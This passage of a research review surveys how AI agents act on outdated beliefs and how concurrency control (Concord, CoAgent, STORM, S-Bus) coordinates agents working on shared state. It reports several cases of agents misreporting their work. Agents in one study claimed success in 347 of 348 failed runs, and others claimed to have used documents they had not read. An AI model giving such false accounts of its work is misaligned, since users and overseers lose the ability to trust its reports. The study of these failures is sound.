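| | Concord | 40 | 4.75 | 389,953 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Files never altered | 40 | 4.58 | 410,820 |
| | No help | 24 | 5.60 | 562,851 |
| | Alert | 31 | 5.83 | 621,379 |
| | Forced comparison | 38 | 8.20 | 903,032 |
| | Concord | 40 | 5.38 | 524,862 |

The models answered every question correctly when the files stayed the same, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the errors. Across the three models, the alert reduced the number of wrong answers from 61 to 40, and the forced comparison reduced it to 15. Concord reduced it to zero and used 46% fewer tokens than the forced comparison.

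It is harder to explain why some agents answered correctly when nothing told them that a file had changed. Some may have happened to reread the file. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so others may have answered from training data rather than from the altered sentence. A test with invented facts, like the shop's threshold, would rule out the second explanation.

### Why an alert is not enough

Liu and colleagues examined GLM's runs in detail. After an alert, GLM reread a file in 18 of the 40 runs and got 17 of them right. In the other 22, it answered without rereading and got only 6 right, a lower rate than with no alert. So the alert seems to have helped only when it led GLM to reread. The comparison isn't clean, because GLM's own behavior determined which runs included a rereading, and in 14 of the 22 the alert arrived only when GLM was already trying to submit an answer.

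An alert of this kind gives an agent a reason to doubt its belief but doesn't include the new information. The agent has to connect the alert to the fact it is relying on, decide that the fact matters, read the file again and use what it finds. Until then, the old sentence is the only specific information it has. An agent may not correct its belief even when it has the new text. With the forced comparison, GLM received the old and new lines together and still gave nine wrong answers.

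Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, found a similar gap in office software. Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changed after the model had seen it. Just before confirmation, the software showed it one of three things:

- With nothing extra, it succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks.
- With a reminder to verify the session and a link to the record, it succeeded in 2.
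- With the same reminder and link plus the current location, it succeeded in 15.

Opus followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder alone. It did much better at approving insurance claims after the policy's limit changed. It looked up the policy again in all ten runs without prompting and got every claim right, while Claude Sonnet 5 looked it up again in one run and got one claim right. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions had no equivalent, so the wording may have led Opus to check.

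Models may be better at choosing between an old and a new version than at doubting an old version when it is the only one they have. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave small models an outdated note inherited from another agent. The larger ones, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, resisted it when they also had a fresh note. Their accuracy fell to about 10% when they had only the outdated note, although they could do most of the tasks without it. This finding is relevant to systems such as CoAgent, which notifies agents of each other's changes to a live computer cluster.

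### How Concord repairs a context

Concord keeps track of where each observation came from, much as a processor keeps track of its cached copies of data in memory. It works in three steps:

1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which file and lines it came from, along with a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. It can look up the source of any observation, and also every observation that came from a given source.
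2. **Invalidation.** When an edit changes the fingerprint, Concord finds the observations that came from that file, including those held by other agents. It marks an observation as invalid only if the edit overlaps the lines the agent read.
3. **Repair.** If the edit is small, Concord overwrites the old text in the agent's context. If it is large, Concord removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

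An edit counts as small if the passage keeps the same number of tokens and at most two tokens or a fifth of them change, whichever is more. It also counts if the old and new versions score at least 0.78 for similarity. Changing the shop's threshold from 100 to 50 replaces one number in a line, so Concord would overwrite the old number in the agent's context, which would then look as if the file had always said 50.

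The agent would grant free shipping on the order of 60, but it wouldn't have noticed the change, because the old figure would no longer be in its context. Concord's perfect scores therefore measure the software around the model, not the model's ability to detect an outdated belief. That hardly matters to a user who only wants the right answer, but it matters more if the agent has already used the old figure in later work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on an old observation. If the agent had written in its plan that orders of 60 pay for shipping, the plan would now contradict the file reading above it, and nothing in the context would explain why.

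The evidence for Concord is also narrow. Each model succeeded in all 40 tasks, but a true success rate as low as 91% is still plausible. The prototype detects only edits made through one patching tool, so it would miss a colleague's change to the threshold made in an ordinary text editor. The altered sentences were probably close in wording to the originals, which suits a method that overwrites small edits.

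The second party was a script that changed an important fact at the worst possible moment and did nothing else. A real teammate might edit the same file five times, leave it half finished, change something irrelevant or explain the edit when asked. Liu and colleagues leave tests with several agents working at once to future work.

### Reusing a method that used to work

An agent can also hold an outdated belief about how a tool works. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renamed the field to `guests`. On the next request, the agent received a tool definition that listed `guests`, but it wrote `attendees` again. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants.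 The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

Each agent did the final task in one of three conditions: with no earlier experience, with experience of the current version, or with experience of the other version. The researchers also varied whether the documentation explained everything the agent needed. These are the success rates for six models:

| Earlier experience | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
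|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| Current version | 100% | 100% |
| Other version | 26–49% | 23% |

Agents with outdated experience did worse than beginners because they stopped checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, every beginner searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of experienced agents did, whether or not their experience was current. With complete documentation, agents reported success in their final reply in 347 of 348 failed runs.

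For agents whose experience was current (the middle row), skipping the documentation saved time and did no harm. If the study had tested only outdated experience, skipping it would have looked like a mistake. The agents' weakness was that they behaved the same way whether their experience was current or outdated, even when they could see the new field name.

A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Success was 99% when an instruction to read the documentation came with the final request, but 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). When the documentation was incomplete, success was only 25% even if the instruction came with the final request, because the agents looked and found no answer.

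Agents were more reliable when told to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch. They succeeded in 91% of tasks with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but made more than twice the usual number of model calls. In another version, the service automatically returned the stored record after every change. Success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the error and did not correct it.

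The way researchers create an agent's history can hide the problem. When Xu and colleagues wrote the history of the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied that step. These agents succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task on their own.

### New facts that silently cancel old ones

In the calendar test, the outdated belief and the new information concern the same thing. The *STALE* benchmark also covers less direct cases. In half of the 400 scenarios Chao and colleagues wrote, the earlier and later remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles breaks a leg.

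They asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all, and hid the two remarks among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. The table compares the best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with CUPMem, a memory system that the researchers built around the much weaker GPT-4o mini:

| System | What changed | Asked directly whether the old fact still holds | Request takes the old fact for granted | Request depends on the new fact |
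|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| | A related fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem | The same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| | A related fact | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini usually detected that the old fact no longer held, but it accepted a user's assumption that it did. An agent working for a confident but out-of-date teammate could easily make the same mistake. CUPMem reviews old memories whenever new evidence arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving the first two kinds of answer. The model was much weaker at planning around the new fact than at those two, which suggests that deleting an old belief is easier than working out what follows from its replacement.

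LightMem, another memory system, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the requests that took the old fact for granted and still answered 99% of those wrongly, so retrieval wasn't the main obstacle either. Newer systems score higher. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports 88% on all 400 scenarios for a system that audits its answers for outdated assumptions, and 37.5% for retrieval alone. However, the auditing system used a different model from CUPMem.

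### Plans whose date has passed

Sometimes nothing has changed except the date. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a conversation in which a user books an event, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, and notes how to prepare. The user later returns and asks how to spend the evening. The researchers kept the conversation and question the same and changed only the date on a clock the model could consult.

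The day before the event, all 40 answers in a matched comparison correctly treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after it, 17 of the 40 still did. These errors rarely came from overlooking the date. Models that show their reasoning gave 346 answers after the event. In 342 of them, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the date had passed, but 116 of those 342 final answers still treated the event as upcoming.

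In a matched set of 123 cases, 73 answers made this error when the model had to find the date itself, and none did when the software added a note saying that the event's date had passed. The models had nearly always worked this out already, so the note added little new information but changed where the information appeared. In *Experience Rot*, position also determined whether agents followed the instruction to read the documentation.

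As a side effect of the note, the models used wording associated with a completed event in 102 of 189 answers, although nobody had said whether the user attended. This count may be too high because it comes from a word search, which would include hedged remarks. Still, a model can replace an outdated belief with an unsupported one. The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek V4 Flash noted the date and then ignored it in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, did so in none of 84.

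### A moving balloon

Even after an agent re-checks, the world may change again before it acts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured the effect of this by having a model, Qwen3.8-27B, click on a balloon drifting across a screen. The model always took the same time to respond, and the only difference was whether the click used the balloon's position when the model started thinking or its latest position before the click. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, the old position gave 0% success and the latest one 100%, so the age of the observation must have caused the difference.

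A small program supplied the new position, so the model didn't have to think again. When Chen and Wang instead restarted the model with a fresh screenshot, it often did worse:

| How the balloon moved | Keep the original click | Restart the model | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
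| One jump, then still | 0% | 99% | 100% |

At 2 pixels per second, the original click was still close enough to hit the balloon, but the model restarted to re-check and took so long that it missed. However, updating the position works only while the plan is still right. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the agent needed a new decision.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* by Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) describes a small model that monitors the screen for such changes. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel an action that the change has made invalid. This raised the success rate on a set of changing web tasks from 39.5% to 44.2%. False alarms are a problem here too, because they discard reasoning that was still good.

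### Measuring each step, with controls

A version of the shop test could measure noticing, re-checking, revising and acting separately. Each measurement needs a matching case in which the threshold stays at 100:

| Step | What to record when the threshold drops to 50 | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | After an alert about the configuration file, does the agent doubt its figure? | After an alert about an unrelated file, does it keep its confidence? |
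| Re-checking | Does it read the configuration file again before answering? | How often does it do so when nothing has changed? |
| Revising | Asked for the threshold, does it answer 50? | Does it answer 100? |
| Acting | Does it give free shipping on an order of 60? | Does it charge for shipping? |

To keep the question about the threshold from prompting another look, researchers could put it to a saved copy of the agent.

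The overall success rate can then be split into parts:

P(right) = P(re-check) · P(right | re-check) + P(no re-check) · P(right | no re-check)

For GLM with an alert, this is 18/40 × 17/18 + 22/40 × 6/22, or 23/40. GLM nearly always used a fresh reading when it had one, so most of its errors came from runs without one.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) also compares runs in which agents checked the relevant note with runs in which they didn't, and finds a larger difference. Agents inherited six short notes and could check the sources of two. One note advised against repeating a certain discount, but a later record had withdrawn that advice. Agents checked this note in 32 of 150 runs and made the right decision in all 32. In the other 118 runs, they made the right decision twice. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on this note, 145 of 150 decisions were right.

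He also ran the test with the advice still in force. In that version, making the agents check the note changed the share of right decisions by less than one percentage point, so the benefit came from the new information rather than from checking itself. The prompts in the two versions were identical until the agents had chosen what to check, so no agent, however capable, could have noticed the change beforehand. The experiment therefore measures which notes agents choose to check. A test of whether agents notice a change has to include a clue, such as an alert, an odd result or a date.

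When there is a clue, a simple measure of noticing is how much more often the agent re-checks when something relevant has changed:

P(re-check | relevant change) − P(re-check | no relevant change)

An agent that rereads every file before every answer would get all 40 of Liu and colleagues' questions right if each reading replaced the last. It would still score 0 on this measure, because it rereads unchanged files as often as changed ones. An agent that re-checks 80% of changed files and 10% of unchanged ones would score 0.7. The unaltered files in Liu and colleagues' control runs show that the questions were answerable, but those runs had no needless alerts, so they don't show how agents respond to such alerts. *STALE* has a similar gap. Something changes in all 400 scenarios, so a system that distrusted every old memory would lose no points when asked whether the old fact still holds.

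*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that overall accuracy can rank an agent that has forgotten everything above one that keeps most of its valid information. In its tests, one agent leaves a team of five, the other four change the shared state, and the first agent returns. In one test, a Qwen model that returned with an empty memory rejected 100% of the outdated items and kept 0% of the valid ones, yet its overall accuracy was 96.4%. With the TRACE method, which decides item by item what the returning agent may still use, the model rejected 98.8% of the outdated items and kept 96.0% of the valid ones, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.3%.

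Constant re-checking may still be the right policy if each check has a low cost. If a belief is outdated with probability p, acting on it would then lose L, and a reliable check costs c, the check is worth making when pL > c. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery address stored 60 days ago in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* If the address has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and a check costs 1, the check isn't worth making before sending routine documents, where a mistake costs 5, but it is before sending something worth 500. They built a system that weighs each check in roughly this way and tested it on cases that included irrelevant changes and no change at all. Checking everything cost an average of 1.98 per task, while their system's checks cost an average of 1.22 and it still approved every safe action.

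## Agents changing a live cluster at the same time

Concord's tests used a script in place of a second agent. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran two agents, each with a real task, on the same live system. Each agent changed something the other had already looked at, and both reported success. Together, their changes left a fault that would not have occurred if the agents had worked one after the other.

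The system was a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. Each program runs as a deployment, which uses a packaged copy of the code called an image. A faulty update had put the wrong image on some deployments, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to read the current image of one deployment, geo, and create a canary with the same image. A canary is a trial copy of a service that later receives a small share of the live traffic.

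| Second | Event | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update has put the wrong image on geo and two other deployments | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments | Three need repair (correct) | Nothing yet |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | Three need repair (correct) | geo has the image B has just read (correct) |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with that image | Three need repair (outdated, since there are now four) | The canary matches geo (correct) |
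| 8.2 | A repairs the three on its list | The repair is complete (false) | The canary matches geo (outdated) |

The canary had no running copies yet, so no alarm would have fired until the next release sent it live traffic. In a later replay, A's repair landed at 15.7 seconds instead of 8.2, but the fault depends on the order of events, not their exact times.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned badly and that a stronger model would have done the same. This is convincing for B, which read geo's image correctly and copied it before it changed, but less so for A. A's final check listed the new canary, which A decided was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. If the list also showed the canary's image, A had the evidence it needed and misjudged its relevance.

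### Comparing the result with a serial order

If A had finished before B started, the canary would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found and repaired all four faulty deployments. Either way, the canary would have ended up with the right image. A run is serializable if it matches some order of running the agents one after another, both in the final state and in what each agent saw along the way. This run matches neither order, so it is not serializable.

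One way to check for this is to work out which agent would have had to go first. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed the deployments before B added one, so A must also come before B. These requirements form a loop, so no order satisfies both. If there is no such loop, the run is always serializable.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe four common errors of this kind in *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*. One is the stale read, which B's canary illustrates. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file, one speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug elsewhere, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. The other two errors involve messages. In one, an agent starts on a plan before a correction reaches it, and in the other, it acts on a message about a situation that someone has since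 changed.

Lost updates also occur in real software. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, using one of the project's own tests.

### Locking and optimistic checking

Databases have two standard ways to guarantee serializability. With locking, an agent must take a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it changes, and it keeps its locks until it finishes. Others can read an item under a shared lock but can't change it. With optimistic checking, agents work without locks and keep their changes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anything it read has changed. If so, the agent starts again. Otherwise, the system publishes the agent's changes.

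Both methods are designed for short tasks. A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing. Locks then block other agents for that whole time, and a failed check throws away minutes of work. Agents also read broadly, for example by searching a whole codebase or listing every deployment, which makes conflicts more likely.

Lyu and colleagues replayed the cluster case with each method. Running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. With locking, both agents took shared locks on most of the cluster at the start. B then couldn't add its canary because A held a lock on the list of deployments, and A couldn't repair geo because B held a lock on it. The system broke this deadlock by cancelling B's work, and B had to wait for A to finish before restarting. The canary was right, but the run took 53.1 seconds.

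Optimistic checking also produced the right canary but took 63.7 seconds, because B failed its check at the end and lost about 32 seconds of work. This may overstate the time the method needs, because Lyu and colleagues say their version cancels an agent at the first conflict. That would have stopped B when A applied its repair, so B would have lost less work.

On a live cluster, an agent often has to make a change to see its effect, so the change can't wait in a buffer. To cancel the agent's work, the system must undo changes that have already happened, and Kubernetes doesn't do this automatically.

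### Why separate files and copies don't help

A common precaution is to give each agent its own files or objects to change. This would not have prevented the error in the cluster, which arose from what the two agents read. A changed three existing deployments and B only created a new one, so they were already changing separate objects.

Giving each agent a separate copy of the cluster wouldn't have helped either. B's copy would have contained the old image, so B would have built the same canary. A's repairs and B's new deployment touch different objects, so a merge would have kept both without reporting a conflict. Nobody can make a working copy of a cluster that is serving live traffic and merge it back later anyway.

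Automatic merging uses data structures called CRDTs (conflict-free replicated data types), which end up the same in every copy, whatever order the changes arrive in. Here every copy would have shown geo with the repaired image and the canary with the faulty one. Geo and the canary are separate objects, so merging each one correctly doesn't enforce the rule that they must match.

### CoAgent's three rules

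CoAgent is software that sits between the agents and the system they change. It gives each agent a rank before work starts and aims for the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. The agents all start at once, and none waits for a lock. Suppose in the online shop, A has rank 1, B has rank 2, and the free-shipping threshold is 100.

1. **Reads follow the order.** An agent sees changes by agents ranked before it, but not by those ranked after it. If B has already lowered the threshold to 50, A still reads 100.
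2. **Late writes go into their proper place.** Changes take effect immediately, so B may write before A does. If both are adding a line to a file, CoAgent undoes B's addition, makes A's and then restores B's. If both are setting the threshold, B's value should win, so CoAgent records A's value but leaves B's in place.
3. **Outdated readers get a notice.** If A changes something that B has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to B's context. B decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. If B has already finished, CoAgent reopens its task.

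The second rule requires a way to undo each change, so every tool first saves what it needs to reverse its action. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reversed. CoAgent holds these back until all agents ranked earlier have finished.

In the cluster, A ranked before B. When A repaired geo, CoAgent notified B of the new image. B read geo again, worked out that only the canary's image was affected and changed it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The run took 32.8 seconds, only a second longer than without coordination. If B had ranked first, CoAgent would have notified A about the canary instead, and A would have had to recognise that it was a fourth deployment to repair.

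Under CoAgent's first rule, A can go on believing that the threshold is 100 after B has changed it to 50, and this still counts as correct because A comes first in the order. Serializability therefore doesn't guarantee that agents act on the latest information. Strict serializability also requires that if one transaction finishes before another starts, it comes earlier in the order.

### Why notices need an order

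Telling every agent about every relevant change isn't enough. Lyu and colleagues show why with two agents, one of which sets x to y/2 while the other sets y to x/2. Suppose x and y both start at 8. If the first agent goes first, x becomes 4 and then y becomes 2. If the second goes first, y becomes 4 and then x becomes 2.

Now let both work at once:

| Step | Everyone gets notices | Only the second agent gets notices |
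|---|---|---|
| Both read 8 and write | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 4, y = 4 |
| After the first notices | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |
| After the next notices | x = 1, y = 1 | No more notices |

When both agents get notices, each correction makes the other agent's work outdated again, so the values keep halving and the agents never finish. With a fixed order, notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so the second agent corrects y once and the run ends at x = 4 and y = 2. This is the same result as running the first agent and then the second.

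### What the guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's result is serializable once every agent has finished and dealt with its notices. Until then, the live system can be in a wrong state, as it was while the canary had the faulty image. The proof also rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, whatever order the tasks ran in.
- Agents change shared state only through registered tools that declare everything they read and write, and they deal with each notice before their next action.
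- An agent that gets a notice correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and corrects exactly the work that depended on the old value.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. CoAgent detects the change, but the agent still has to correct its belief and act on the correction, and the earlier tests with alerts showed that agents often don't. CoAgent's notices do include the new value, and in the clinic-booking test, supplying the new value helped far more than a reminder alone.

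The second assumption is also hard to meet. If a human operator repaired geo from an ordinary terminal, nothing would trigger a notice from CoAgent to B. A command can also cause further changes in a cluster that its tool doesn't declare. Lyu and colleagues use another agent, the ToolSmith, to build the tools. It can inspect the system but not change it. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks, and agents using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line. The researchers attribute this gain to the tools' hints about what to look for, so it isn't evidence that the declarations were complete.

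### Results on ten workloads

In the main test, the researchers took ten existing tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a live cluster, and paired each with a second task they designed to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Method | Speed compared with one after the other | Tokens compared with one after the other | Interruptions per run |
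|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | None |
| Locking | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic checking | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | None |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs gave a valid result. Locking and optimistic checking were much more reliable but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. CoAgent kept most of that benefit, with a success rate about 5 percentage points below that of running the agents one after another. In five of its 100 runs, an agent misjudged how a notice it received affected the task.

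With 100 runs, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. This rate covers only misjudgements that spoiled the result, because an agent that needlessly redid work after a harmless change would still pass. Errors would also add up in longer tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of misjudging each important change would misjudge at least one of ten such changes about 40% of the time. The 13% figure measures how badly these pairs conflict, not how often agents conflict in ordinary use. Each run involved only two agents, so the test doesn't show how CoAgent handles larger teams.

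### Checking what an agent has read before it writes

Two other systems reject a change if the agent based it on information that has changed since the agent read it. The first, described in *S-Bus*, another 2026 paper by Khan, handles notes and documents that agents fetch from a server. It logs each request to reconstruct what an agent has read. In the paper's example, one agent switches a project's database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing code for PostgreSQL. S-Bus rejects the other two agents' work when they submit it, and they reread the database description.

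The log is incomplete because agents also use text they fetched earlier. Within a single step, only 26.1% of agents' references to shared items came with a visible request. A log kept for a whole session covered 99.8% of the references agents reported, but agents often claimed to have used items they hadn't, so Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

S-Bus and two ordinary databases using the same kind of check handled 427,308 conflicts without letting one agent overwrite another's changes. But this doesn't show the agents' work was better. When each agent wrote to its own item, a language model judged all the results coherent, whether or not the agents had read outdated information. When all the agents wrote to one shared item, the model found contradictions in 100% of results with S-Bus and 85.6% without it, because S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, even those that disagreed.

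Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built STORM for agents that edit the same codebase. It gives every file a version number and records the version each agent read. An agent may write only if

v(read) = v(now) for every file it has read.

Otherwise STORM rejects the write, returns the current file and lists what else has changed. The agent loses one edit instead of the whole task. These are the average shares of tests passed on 16 Python projects:

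| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but a single agent did better than STORM with two of the three. If all the tests count equally, so that large projects dominate, STORM comes first with all three models. With Claude, a team that shared a workspace but had only instructions to stay out of each other's files scored 65.4%, so sharing a workspace was not enough by itself. STORM also had agents leave comments explaining their edits, so its check may not account for the whole difference.

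Neither system would necessarily have prevented the bad canary. When B created it at 6.1 seconds, geo hadn't changed since B read it, so the check would have passed. It would also have passed when A made its repairs, because the deployments A had read hadn't changed and A had never read the new canary. To catch this, the check would also have to detect changes to A's list of deployments. A check before writing can't help an agent whose information goes out of date after its last write. In that case, CoAgent can reopen the finished task.

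### Would better models be enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures people blame on poor communication are really conflicts over shared state, and that designers should build concurrency control in from the start. They limit this claim to agents that read or change shared state while others do, and they discuss the trade-offs without testing them. They answer three main objections. (A fourth, that existing tools such as code branches and automated tests already cover the problem, resembles the second.)

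The first objection is that capable models will resolve conflicts themselves. CoAgent gives this some support, since it leaves the hardest judgement to the model, and a better model would probably misjudge fewer notices. A more careful agent A might also have repaired the canary when the canary appeared in its final check.

Yang and colleagues reply that as more agents join, a conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 5% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is about 90%. But a conflict isn't necessarily a failure, since a good agent may resolve it. A better reply is that a model can't respond to a change it has no evidence of. B could have read geo again before reporting success, but A might have made its repair a second later.

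*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how much the rules matter for a given model. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. When all five acted at once without talking, they got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random moves. Gemini's rate fell to 0 in 20 runs when the prompt gave a fixed rule for which fork to pick up first, and also when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move. One round of messages made almost no difference.

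The authors conclude that the protocol, not the model's ability, determines the outcome. But the models' rates differed widely under the same rules, and a better model might come up with the fork rule on its own. The other agents would still need to follow a compatible rule, which is easier to arrange from outside.

### Would ordinary database methods be enough?

The second objection is that databases solved these problems long ago. Khan's study of concurrency errors found that a form of optimistic checking increased token use by about 8% on one workload, with no clear increase on others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude. These increases are much smaller than people commonly assume.

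Khan's results are hard to compare with CoAgent's because a failed check wastes different amounts of work. In Khan's tests, an agent reads, generates one response and writes, so it loses only that response. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, it loses a whole task. The frequency of conflicts also matters. If each attempt fails with probability q and the agent starts again, it needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, or about 1.09 if q is 0.08 and 2 if q is 0.5. Optimistic checking therefore suits short steps that rarely conflict.

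Databases can also distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones if someone specifies the difference in advance. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. An audit note changes the snapshot's version number but does no harm, while a failed validation makes publishing unsafe. In their tests, a check of version numbers blocked 80% of safe actions after a harmless change. That figure depends on the mix of test cases, because the check blocks an action after any change to the record it covers. A check of the actual safety conditions blocked no safe actions and allowed no unsafe ones when the conditions covered the danger, but it missed all five dangers that the researchers had left out of the conditions.

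They also found that the software should record which version an agent read instead of asking the agent. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote down a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, so the check approved an action based on outdated information. Across three small models, this let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the software kept the record.

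Yang and colleagues reply that database methods need redesigning for agents, because agents are slow, unpredictable and work in ordinary language. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) adds that a database protects only the data it contains. For example, a purchasing agent may rely on a supplier's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is thinking, the certificate file doesn't change, so the database still accepts the order. The paper's system prevents such outside facts from changing until the order is final, which requires the cooperation of whoever controls them.

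The two sides overlap, since CoAgent's ranking, reversible actions and treatment of late writes all come from database research. CoAgent's main addition is to let the agent decide what a conflict affects, which is most useful when nobody can list the safety conditions beforehand.

### When eventual agreement is enough

The third objection is that agents can work freely as long as their copies agree in the end. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes coding agents that share a workspace built on CRDTs and claim each file before writing to it. They did better than agents without coordination, even though they didn't always follow the protocol. Yang and colleagues reply that copies can agree and still be wrong, and the canary case supports this.

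For some tasks, however, agreement really is enough, and a theorem called CALM (consistency as logical monotonicity) identifies them. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. This means that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. In symbols, if P(S) is what the program concludes from the facts S, then

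S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

They compare two similar problems. In the first, several machines look for deadlocks by exchanging facts about which task is waiting for which. Once a machine finds a loop, no further fact can remove it, so the machine can report the deadlock at once. In the second, the machines look for data they can delete because nothing refers to it any more. A machine that has found no reference can't delete the data yet, because another machine may still report one. It must first establish that it has heard everything relevant, which requires coordination.

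*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies this to a notebook shared by agents. The agents don't need locks if they only add entries, but they need some way to coordinate if they edit each other's entries.

Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, tested the distinction on ten office tasks with three models. In tasks where the agents' contributions added up, such as writing separate parts of a marketing campaign, uncoordinated agents produced valid results 90% to 100% of the time. In four tasks where they had to divide a limited resource, such as a budget, they never produced a valid result. Coordination largely fixed this but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. The experiment's design made failure likely because the uncoordinated agents saw only their own part of the task, and giving each a fixed share of the budget beforehand might have avoided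 the problem. Ju also found that three of ten business tasks changed category when he divided the work differently.

CALM also helps explain which beliefs can go out of date. The statement "geo had this image at 4.5 seconds" stays true whatever happens later, so agents can share it freely, but "geo has this image now" is true only if nobody has changed it since. A's belief that only three deployments needed repair similarly depended on there being no fourth. Both agents acted on conclusions that new information could overturn, without knowing whether they had all the relevant facts.

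*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable result and shows that when a task needs coordination, the system must make a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out some of the possible results. In an election with three voters, two matching votes settle the winner without a commitment. If only two votes have arrived and they differ, declaring that nobody has won requires closing the polls. CoAgent's ranking can be seen as such a commitment. Either order of the two agents would have produced a good canary, and choosing an order at the start determines which agent must correct its work when the other changes something.

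## What task scores and failure audits show and miss

The two agents on the live cluster both reported success, although together they had left a fault. Even a correct result doesn't show that the beliefs behind it are up to date. Suppose the file in the online shop now sets free shipping at 50, but an agent still thinks it starts at 100. The agent will correctly ship an order of 120 for free and charge shipping on an order of 30. Only an order from 50 to 99 exposes the error. If one order in 20 falls in that range, a test of ten orders will miss the outdated belief about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

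### Right answers with wrong facts behind them

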